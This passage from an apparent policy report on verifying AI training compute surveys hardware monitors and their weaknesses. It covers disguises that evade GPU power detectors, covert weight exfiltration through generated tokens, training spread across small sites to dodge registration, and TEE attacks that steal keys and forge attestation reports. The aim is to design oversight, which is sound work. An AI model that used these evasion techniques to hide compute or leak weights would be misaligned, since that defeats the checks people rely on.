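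The four disguises tested reduced training speed by 28–69%. At the upper end, a prover would need more than three times as many chip-hours for the same training. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of recordings, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The classifier detected 48–88% of those recordings, and adding a rule that checked for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%.

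Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work, so they may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. The H200 experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* avoids this by comparing the current with recordings of the operator's declared work and flagging anything unfamiliar. On the test day, the researcher hid 188 short episodes of training in ordinary inference, some lasting only five seconds. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But only about half an hour of that was inference, and the GPU was idle for the rest, so a busy server could produce several false alarms an hour.

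Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would produce about 270,000 alarms a day across 100,000 GPUs. Nobody could investigate that many, so probes of this kind would suit a small, changing sample of chips. An alarm would also show only that the GPU was doing something undeclared, since the monitor reacted as strongly to harmless scientific calculations as to training.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. When the researcher left some declared work out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost all the time, which would at least alert the verifier to a problem. Mixing a little training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold was much worse. When training made up about 5% of them, the monitor no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all, and it raised no extra alarms to reveal the fault. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would have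 suggested that it was working. An inspector would have to watch the operator closely while making the recordings, repeat them on several days, and test the monitor with both disguised and undisguised training.

### A meter on the whole building

One meter on a data centre's power supply would be far cheaper to install and guard than a probe on every GPU. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched for the training rhythm with a method that astronomers use to track faint, drifting signals in gravitational-wave data.

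In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. If it averages its readings over a full second, the method detects only about a third of the runs.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows exactly how the detector works, and tested eight ways of hiding from it. Only one worked well, which was to make the training's rhythm extremely irregular. In its strongest form, it hid the training in 73% of the five-minute periods. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, and weak evidence from many periods adds up. By combining a day's data, they caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Longer metering would have caught almost none of the remaining 13%.

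With this disguise, the model learns less from the same amount of computation, although the chips run just as fast. In a test on one GPU, a small model needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss, and 267% more with a different version of the disguise. A prover who needs nearly twice as many chip-hours must also account for them to a verifier who tracks compute use.

The weak point of this study is its power data, all of which came from a mathematical model of a data centre because operators don't publish such measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part of the model themselves. A real data centre may also contain equipment that smooths its power draw for the sake of the electricity grid. They did not simulate equipment powerful enough to erase the rhythm of training, though they suggest placing a second meter between such equipment and the chips. Large batches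 of inference that run in step could also look like training, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

### Taps on the network

Hidden training is of limited use if the results can't leave the building, so Cankaya and colleagues propose to hash all the traffic going in and out. Their device would also overwrite spare parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the prover and the verifier generate together. It would send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.

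The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A replay of an answer has to allow for small differences between chips, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden traffic could reach 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in less than three days. Exactly repeatable text generation would remove most of this room.

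Smaller secrets are harder to contain. A short file of settings learned from hundreds of discarded runs would get out through even a very low-bandwidth channel. The prover could also use it for the next declared run in the same building.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested only a small software simulation of the packet processing, so there is no measured rate of detection or false alarms.

| Check | How far researchers have tested it | Training it detects | False alarms | Cost of hiding |
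|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 98.9%; 43–87% against evaders who had studied it | 3.1% of other work | Slower training |
| Probe, learning from examples | One GPU | 97% accuracy overall; 48–88% for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Part of the 3% total error | 28–69% of training speed |
| Probe, compared with declared work | One GPU | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | No figure |
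| Meter on the building | Simulation | At least 96% in five minutes; 87% in a day for the strongest disguise | 1% of five-minute periods; about 0.1% per day | 93–267% more computation |
| Taps on outside connections | Design and a small software simulation | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### How independent the checks are

If two checks each miss 10% of hidden runs for unrelated reasons, only 1% should escape both. The reasons these checks miss runs are partly related, though. Rahman and Tajdari measured different things from Gargiulo and Kulp, with different equipment, but both pairs got their worst results from the same disguise, light fine-tuning mixed into inference. A disguise that works against one check is therefore more likely to work against the other.

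That disguise would be a poor way to pretrain a frontier model, because training this way would be slow and would change only a small part of the weights. It could still remove a model's safeguards. The monitors therefore have the same weakness as random inspections, which catch large runs easily but miss small ones.

The meter on the building is more independent because it looks for a rhythm across thousands of chips. But it searches for one dominant run, and a data centre permitted to do some training will show a rhythm anyway. Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector can't tell which run a signal belongs to or how much computation the run uses. No monitor in the table could verify a completeness claim such as Anthropic's, that it did not begin pretraining its next model during certain weeks, if the company was training anything else at the time. The monitors can support a claim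 that a particular building did no training at all, which is what would be required of chips declared for inference only.

### Training spread over many small sites

Frontier training has needed large buildings because the chips exchange so much data. Newer methods need far less communication because groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their results. A developer could use these methods to spread a run over many sites, each too small to attract attention, connected by ordinary internet links.

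Rahman modelled whether a developer could use this to evade a rule that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This was the strictest proposal Rahman found. Rahman assumed that every site stays below that limit, the connections carry 100 megabits per second, and the developer is willing to train for up to two years.

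| Computation in the run | Sites | Cost of the hardware | Size of an ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first column already accounts for the computation lost when the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The last column also accounts for each small site's limited memory, which forces the developer to train a small model for much longer than is efficient. In the bottom row, the developer therefore uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, to get a model about as good as an ordinary run a fifth of that size would produce.

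That loss is less reassuring than it might have been a few years ago. If Kaplan is right that Anthropic trained some of its best models of 2026 with under 10^26 operations, a developer with equally good algorithms could train a capable model with 2 × 10^25.

The bottom row is also the least certain. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 groups of chips and 16 billion weights. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, had about 73 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a 200th of the amount in the bottom row. Covenant-72B went better than the model had predicted, and Rahman then updated the model. The result for 10^25 FLOP extrapolates much less far beyond published runs, and a run of that size would cost $31 million, which many companies could afford.

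Rahman proposes also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under a limit on computing power and still hold a large model. With the memory limit, a developer avoiding registration would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. The rule would make such a run easier to notice, but not impossible.

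A register of individual chips deals with the problem more directly than a register of clusters. Shavit's formula doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a run of 115,000 H100-days leaves the same number of snapshots whether the chips are in one hall or in 34 rented offices. Either way, the verifier has to inspect 62 chips a month to find a snapshot. The small sites matter only if their chips are missing from the register or don't log. Rahman points out that a run spread over many sites can mix different kinds of chip, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to those it owns openly.

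Rahman thinks monitoring the internet would not help much, because the sites exchange too little data to stand out from other customers. Rahman has more confidence in checking where registered chips are. A chip could answer signed questions from servers at known locations, and since signals can't travel faster than light, the delay in its answers limits how far away it can be. If many chips stopped answering, that alone would be a warning. Current chips lack this feature, and an update could not add it to many of them.

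People may be the best source of evidence. Workers have to buy, install and repair the machines at hundreds of sites. Any of these workers could report the project, and finding one site may expose the rest. As a model for AI, Rahman points to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Accountants could look for unexplained purchases of chips, and inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

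These measures work much better against a company than against a government. Rahman rates rewards for informants as highly effective against private groups but of little use against states, where an informant may have nobody safe to tell. A state that makes its own chips could also keep some off the register from the start, unless it let inspectors into its factories.

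## Which attacks on the hardware remain?

Signed reports, weight snapshots and signed sensor readings are evidence only if the owner of the chips can't forge them. Chip makers designed their protections against forgery for customers who rent machines in someone else's guarded building, so the protections are much weaker when the suspect owns the building.

### The operator as the suspect

Confidential computing treats all of a cloud operator's software as hostile. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all promise protection even if an attacker controls the server's whole operating system. But the operator usually houses the server too. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, note that AMD's design protects against the operator's software but assumes its staff won't tamper with the running hardware.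 Memory encryption stops some physical attacks, such as removing the memory and reading it later, but Intel and AMD explicitly exclude active tampering from what their designs protect against, according to Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) in *Proof of Cloud*.

This trade-off is sensible for a cloud customer, because the large cloud companies have armed guards and biometric locks, and a provider caught tampering with customers' machines would lose its business. But a developer that has to prove something about its own training run employs the guards, so it has physical access to the hardware and can take as long as it likes to tamper with it.

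Tools for checking AI claims often keep the assumption from cloud computing that attackers lack physical access to the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that uses Intel's TDX and an H100 to prove properties of generative models. It assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and leaves physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU, out of scope. Its proofs are therefore good evidence if the only possible cheat is an administrator, but much weaker evidence if the hardware's owner might carry out such attacks.

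Blockchain networks are the closest precedent for using TEEs to guard against the machine's owner. Some let anyone join with their own computer if it presents a valid attestation report, so they rely on the report instead of trusting a stranger who has physical access to the machine. Researchers have broken several of these systems.

### Keys taken from processors

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server. The attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which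 an owner has. Estimates of the time needed range from three to fifteen minutes.

With the key, the researchers could sign any report. They forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

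Intel's customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

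One attack on an older AMD processor requires no physical access, only control of the server's firmware, which every owner has. AMD had prepared for firmware flaws by having each chip derive a new signing key for every firmware version from one root secret. Someone who has the key for an old version can't use it to work out the keys for newer ones, which was meant to let verifiers safely accept reports from patched machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that software alone could recover the root secret on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with its current TEE. An attacker with that secret can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

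Shen and Qin sent AMD the last part of the attack in April. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on another attack, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. That vulnerability is in code built permanently into the chip, so an update can't remove it. A software attack is also easier to repeat than a physical one, since nobody has to visit each server.

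### Altered firmware and memory

Even if the signing key is safe, the measurements are useful only if the chip is running the firmware it reports. Shen and Qin describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers physically disturbed AMD's security processor so that it loaded firmware AMD had not signed. The attack worked on three generations of processors. Petrie and Aarne warn that other devices without specific protection are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An owner who did this to an accelerator running Shavit's logging firmware could replace that firmware with a version that records harmless weights.

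Hardware makers can fix some firmware flaws. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google found a weakness in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, because of how AMD processors checked microcode updates. AMD issued a fix and raised the version number, so a verifier can reject machines that haven't installed the fix.

Other gaps arise because the attestation report omits something. In 2025, researchers showed that a server's operator could run its own code inside a protected virtual machine while the measurements still looked correct, because the measurements didn't cover some of the configuration data that the operator supplies. Intel's design can measure this data if the cloud provider sets it up properly. But according to the Ritual engineer, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for the data, so customers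 have nothing to compare the measurements with.

A training certificate is also reliable only if nobody can change the CPU's memory, which holds the data that the training program has hashed. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced an attack called Battering RAM that defeats the protection of that memory. The attacker needs a hardware module costing less than 50 euros and limited physical access to the server's motherboard. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack affects Intel's SGX, an older TEE, and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, and lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents.

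The same team published a related attack in 2024, and both companies responded with software fixes. AMD's firmware now checks the memory at startup and includes the result in its reports, but Battering RAM gets past this check. The owner of an affected server might be able to change the training data after the program hashes it, or change the list of hashes before the program signs it, although the published work doesn't include a test on a training run.

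Servers with H100s generally use the newer DDR5 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, but it only reads the encrypted memory traffic and does not alter it. NVIDIA considers the GPU's own memory safe from common physical tools, but a government laboratory could use others.

### A genuine report from the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without an NVIDIA key. They forged a CPU report with the stolen Intel key and then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

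This worked because an NVIDIA report doesn't identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A verifier can link the two only through the CPU's report, and even Intel's combined service collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently. If the CPU's report is false, nothing connects the GPU to the workload. The verifier's random number shows only that a genuine GPU responded recently, not where that GPU is.

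After TEE.fail, an NVIDIA report still proves that a genuine GPU with approved firmware responded to a request. But when the CPU's owner is the suspect, the report is no longer good evidence that the GPU took part in the declared work. Most of what a verifier wants to know also depends on the CPU. In the example certificate for the 8-billion-weight model, the hashes of the training program, the data and the final weights all depend on the CPU's signature. A developer with a stolen Intel key could train on any data, without hardware protection, and sign a certificate that lists a harmless dataset.

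GPU reports are still useful for counting chips. Each contains the GPU's unique number, so a verifier that keeps a list of these numbers would notice if one GPU produced the reports for hundreds. A developer that claims to have used 3,200 GPUs has to produce reports from 3,200 genuine ones.

A draft standard published through the IETF, an internet standards body, describes combined reports on Microsoft's cloud. It is meant for customers who need proof that the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPUs belong together. The standard would make it harder for an attacker without any keys to mix reports. But if the proof relies on the CPU's signature, someone who has stolen the CPU's key can forge the proof too.

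### After a key is stolen

Someone with a stolen key can sign reports on another computer for any workload, including programs that never ran. But the maker's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a verifier that checks processor identities would notice 400 servers signing as the same one. To forge reports for a whole cluster, the developer would need a key from every server. At 15 minutes each, 400 servers would take 100 hours of work, which is little for a company but would involve staff who might reveal the forgery.

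A chip that signs reports about its own work has to hold a secret key, which an attacker could extract. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a circuit that only checks licences avoids this problem because it needs to store just a public key. The paper's design is meant to withstand a clandestine project with a billion dollars, a million times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment.

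The usual remedy for a stolen key is for the maker to revoke it by publishing a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. But the maker has no reason to do this until someone discovers the theft, and the theft leaves the original key in place and the server working as before. A careful thief might also use the key only once.

Revocation is harder still when an attack works on a whole class of processors. A verifier could refuse all reports from EPYC Milan and ask the developer to use a newer processor. It can't easily do the same with TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues say affected nearly all server TEEs on sale at the time. They tested Intel and AMD processors but not the NVIDIA-designed CPUs in the newer Rubin racks. Refusing every affected processor would leave most honest developers unable to prove anything.

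A theft also casts doubt on older records. Suppose investigators discover in June that someone has stolen a server's key, and the verifier holds a training certificate dated March. If the theft happened in April, the certificate is sound as long as the verifier received it in March. If the verifier received it only in June, the developer may have forged it the week before. Often only the thief knows when the theft happened. AMD first disclosed the flaw behind the Milan attack in 2021, so someone may have exploited it years before Shen and Qin published their work.

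Verifiers can limit the damage from a stolen key by collecting signed hashes throughout a run instead of at the end. A developer who later steals a key can't rewrite the hashes already collected, but one who planned the fraud from the start could still send false hashes. A verifier would need replay to find out whether those hashes describe a real training run.

A dishonest developer could also exploit this doubt. If an accurate record showed that the developer broke a rule, it could claim that a thief had forged the record, and could leak its own key to make the claim believable. An agreement would therefore need to hold developers responsible for everything signed with their keys until they report a theft.

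### Proving where a machine is

Because someone with physical access can steal keys, most current defences try to show that the machine is somewhere nobody can attack it. Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud does this with a TPM, the component that keeps a running record of the software a machine loads. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and the verifier compares the TPM's record with the measurements in the CPU's report. If they match, both should come from the same physical machine in the provider's data centre.

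Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors. It wouldn't yet work with AMD's reports, which cover only what a virtual machine loads at launch. The scheme treats the data centre as a neutral third party, on the assumption that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking a customer's machine. Rezabek (2026) notes that in ordinary cloud use, the hardware's owner, the manager of the host software and the operator of the virtual machine are often the same entity. A developer that trains in its own data centre would be certifying itself, with no neutral third party involved.

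The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members have to witness a machine in person or gather other strong evidence, and a majority has to approve each new entry (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). This is slow and expensive, but it doesn't depend on trusting a single company.

Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, is simpler. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its reports or in the maker's certificates. An organisation signs the identifiers of the processors it manages, and a verifier checks that the identifier linked to a report is one of them. A report signed with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to an identifier the organisation hasn't signed. The check adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version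 only in emulation because no production hardware existed. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker.

TEE Anchor covers CPUs but not GPUs. Sakurai also excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so the scheme depends on the organisation's physical security and honesty. An auditor or inspectorate could take on the organisation's role instead of the developer, signing the identifiers of processors in rooms where it controls access and keeping the signing key.

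Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for its own processors. It helps with recovery from a theft because a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which invalidates the old endorsement, so forged reports under the old identity fail. The Ritual engineer calls it the most important near-term development, but found that Google's ordinary protected virtual machines didn't yet carry a signature proving that they ran in Google's data centres. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get measurements that look the same. Microsoft's cloud provides such a signature, but customers can't fully check the Microsoft software beneath their virtual machines.

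### Sealing the hardware

Better memory encryption would remove the weakness that both TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, which reveals patterns to an observer. Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel needed to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Sakurai says that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Such a fix also wouldn't stop other attacks, including the software attack on Milan.

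A sealed enclosure would protect against more kinds of physical attack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, and a tamper-responsive one also reacts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-responsive enclosure that erases the signing key and can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for verifying past work, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. They want a tamper response for promises about future work, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal and keep using the device.

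A seal around the accelerator alone would not stop TEE.fail, which targets the CPU's memory. The flexHEG design avoids this problem because the guarantee processor signs its own claims and its memory is inside the sealed enclosure. A seal on an ordinary server would have to cover the CPU and its memory too, and technicians open servers regularly to replace failed parts. Someone the verifier trusts would have to watch each repair or reseal the server afterwards.

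The verifier also has to inspect the seals. Suppose a developer has 12,500 eight-GPU servers and has tampered with 400 of them. If the GPUs are H100s, the 3,200 in those servers would take about a year at full speed to perform 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice. Inspecting 71 servers at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the developer needed to tamper with only one server, the chance would be about 0.6%.

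A developer may sometimes need to compromise only a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues describe rules that would limit how many chips can work together, and warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A good verification system should therefore force a cheater to tamper with many machines, for example by requiring each server to sign for its own share of the run.

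Without seals, an owner can remove the equipment after taking the key, and an inspector who opens the server a month later may find nothing unusual. The inspector can still check that the processor is the one on the register, but Scher and Thiergart caution that a plain serial number won't stop a determined cheater. They prefer chips that prove their identity with a secret key or with tiny physical irregularities that are hard to copy, which they estimated were one to three years away. They estimated that enclosures that destroy the chip's abilities when someone breaks in were one to five years away.

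Enclosures also have practical drawbacks. Petrie and Aarne want the whole flexHEG system to fit standard racks, work with existing cooling and rarely raise false alarms. Their rough guess is that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary use and perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation. False alarms matter most if the enclosure disables the chip. If one enclosure in a thousand did this by mistake each year, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them.

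### A commercial auditor and a rival state

Ansari argues that governance hardware need only offer a good chance of detecting tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute protection is unrealistic. How good that chance must be depends on who might cheat. The table shows which defences I think would be enough.

| Defence | Commercial auditor checking a company | State checking a rival state |
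|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | Yes, if the company rents from an independent provider | No |
| TEE Anchor | Yes, if someone other than the company signs and controls access | Only if the verifier's own inspectors do both |
| Memory encryption that varies with each write | A useful addition, but not available on current servers | Not enough alone |
| Tamper-evident enclosures with random inspections | Yes | For past runs, if both sides trust the seals |
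| Tamper-responsive enclosures | More than it needs | For promises about future use |
| Later inspection without seals | Weak evidence | No |

An auditor can rely on a cloud provider because both are subject to laws that make fraud risky. To forge reports in a rented data centre, the audited company would need help from the provider or from an insider with access to the servers, and anyone involved could later testify. If the company owns its data centre, the auditor should ask for seals and unannounced visits. Even without these, attestation would make accidental misreporting less likely and force a dishonest company to commit deliberate, provable fraud.

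A state can order its cloud providers to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and come with a gag order. A certificate from a provider in the rival's territory is therefore little more reliable than the rival's own word. A state can also afford chip laboratories and may have help from the chip's maker.

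Baker and colleagues say that using the AI chips' own security features for verification raises severe security problems, and that insecure chips may have to be replaced. Until then, a state should treat signed reports from its rival's existing chips as declarations, which it can test with replay and with power meters installed by its own inspectors.

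## Can parties who distrust the chip maker, or each other, rely on this evidence?

Seals and inspections can stop the owner of the chips from forging evidence, but not the chip maker. NVIDIA creates the secret key in each of its GPUs, signs the firmware, publishes the hashes that verifiers compare with the measurements, and decides which certificates to revoke. A maker that wanted to help a customer cheat, or whose government ordered it to, would have several ways to do so.

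| What the maker does | What a dishonest maker could achieve | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies the factory keys | Valid reports from chips that don't exist | A count of physical chips that doesn't match the reports |
| Signs firmware and publishes its hashes | Approved firmware that gives false readings | Outsiders reading the source code and rebuilding the firmware from it |
| Revokes certificates | Reports from an honest developer that suddenly fail | A revocation that the maker can't justify |
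| Designs the chip | A hidden function that no report mentions | Comparing finished chips with the design |

The maker could do all of this without entering the developer's data centre, so an inspector there would find nothing wrong.

The maker also depends on other companies. Most chip designers own no factories and rely on offshore ones, especially for the most advanced chips, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency. One of the threats NIST analyses is that several suppliers could work together to insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. An honest maker could therefore vouch for a chip that someone else had altered.

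### Who is checking whom

A regulator in the chip maker's own country can rely on this evidence most easily. It can demand the maker's records and prosecute fraud, and a maker that faked reports for one customer would risk its whole business. Signed reports are therefore fairly good evidence for this regulator, except when the developer is also the maker, as Google is when it trains on its own TPUs.

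A foreign regulator is in a weaker position. If the European Commission checks an American developer that uses NVIDIA chips, it can threaten both companies' sales in Europe, but it can't stop the American government from giving NVIDIA secret orders. I doubt this matters much for ordinary compliance, because the American government has little to gain from falsifying one company's compute figure.

The foreign regulator can also reduce its dependence on the maker. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors chip production should publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that anyone can compare the lists. NVIDIA already supplies such a list for offline checks. If other parties published theirs, a key that NVIDIA had listed for a nonexistent chip would appear only on NVIDIA's list.

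The same kind of report can be good evidence for one rival state and almost worthless to another. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training and both used NVIDIA chips. American inspectors could put some trust in NVIDIA's signature on a report from a Chinese data centre, but Chinese inspectors could put very little trust in its signature on a report from an American one, because the US government has power over NVIDIA. China would also have more reason to fear that the chips were spying on it. If both countries used Chinese-designed chips, the United States would have these problems instead.

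In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Cankaya therefore wants a system that doesn't depend on any single chain of trust.

### Open designs for the root of trust

The circuits that hold the key and check the firmware are usually trade secrets, but two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish theirs. OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, and Caliptra is a block that companies can build into a larger chip. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's components.

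OpenTitan took about seven years to reach a product. In March 2026, Google announced that laptops with the first OpenTitan chip, made by Nuvoton, were on sale (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). lowRISC, an engineering company that works on the project, said Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres later that year.

It is harder to find out which AI accelerators contain either design. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan as part of Google's Titan security chips and Caliptra as part of its roots of trust "at the silicon level", but doesn't mention TPUs in that list. ABI Research, a market analyst, counts NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft among Caliptra's core members. Members' accelerators don't necessarily use the design, so a verifier would have to ask about each model of chip.

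Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German laboratory, worked with OpenTitan's design teams to test engineering samples and production chips against a strong attacker. The tests led to several improvements for future versions, which is an encouraging sign for the process, but chips already made keep their old circuits.

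An open root of trust solves only part of the problem. A verifier could confirm from the published design that the root of trust would measure the accelerator's firmware correctly, but still not know what the firmware does. The maker would also still install the keys. That may be changing, because CHIPS Alliance, the group that runs Caliptra, published a programme for an October 2026 industry conference that included a talk by Google and AMD engineers on provisioning device identities for data-centre operators and their tenants. If a verifier could add its own identity, the maker's certificate would no longer be the only one.

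### Firmware that several parties must sign

At present an accelerator accepts firmware if its maker has signed it. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor, their small monitoring chip, accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The chip hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

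Suppose an update needs signatures from k of nine signers, four from each of two rival blocs and one neutral. With k = 5, one bloc could win over the neutral signer and impose an update on the other. With k = 6, every update needs at least one signature from each bloc, but either bloc can block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change who signs future updates, so the signers should guard that power most closely.

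A signature helps only if the signer knows what it is signing, so each party would need the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same firmware from it. CENSUS found that neither Google nor Intel offered this for parts of their protected servers. The scheme also can't cover code built permanently into the chip, because updates can't change that code.

Signers may also want to prove that they did not approve something. A party can easily show a signature, but to prove that none exists, it would need hardware evidence from every device that holds its signing key.

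### Comparing finished chips with the design

Even a published design and jointly signed firmware don't prove that the factory built the chip as designed. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, divides this check into four problems. Inspectors need to establish whether the keys in the chip are trustworthy, obtain a reliable blueprint, examine the chip, and convince people who weren't present that the examination was honest.

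Inspectors would examine a random sample, because detailed scans usually destroy the chip. If a maker had altered 1% of a large shipment, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If it had altered 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%. Scrapping 300 accelerators at roughly $30,000 each would cost $9 million. Small guarantee processors would be much cheaper to scan, and simpler to check because they have far fewer transistors. According to Baker and colleagues, automatically matching a scanned chip to its design files is an unsolved research problem.

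The scan must also be able to detect the change. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers built a Trojan by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the Trojan is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the known ways to check chips from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks by neutral bodies, strictest for the chips where an attack would do most harm. They also want ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing their secrets. Cankaya and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the survey, that nobody can repair a compromised chip once it is in use,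 whether the attacker altered its dopants, hid a malicious circuit block in a design bought from another company, or substituted a different piece of silicon inside the package.

I think the layered approach is realistic for a few thousand small monitoring chips that both sides watch from design to installation. It looks much less realistic for accelerators, which companies make in the millions and change every year or two.

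Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to rely less on scanning. One is to run the monitoring program on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure makes anomalies easier to spot, and a saboteur at the factory can't know exactly which circuits the user will set up. The other is to install guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accept a result when at least two of them produce it. If each processor had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, there would be a 2.8% chance that at least two were. But three designs made in the same factory would not be independent, and using more suppliers also raises the chance that a compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

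### Evidence without a shared chip

Cankaya advises the field to largely give up on building processors that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build jointly trusted electronics for three decades, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The alternative is for each side to rely on its own processors and use them to check the other's. Devices on the data centre's cables record hashes of the traffic, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design. The audit then takes place in a sealed-off room inside the prover's facility:

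1. The verifier picks a random sample of the hashes and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
2. The prover brings in the original data and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. The verifier's computer and the prover's computer separately confirm that the data match the hashes, and each repeats the computation.
4. Each computer tests whether the work followed the agreed rules.
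5. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

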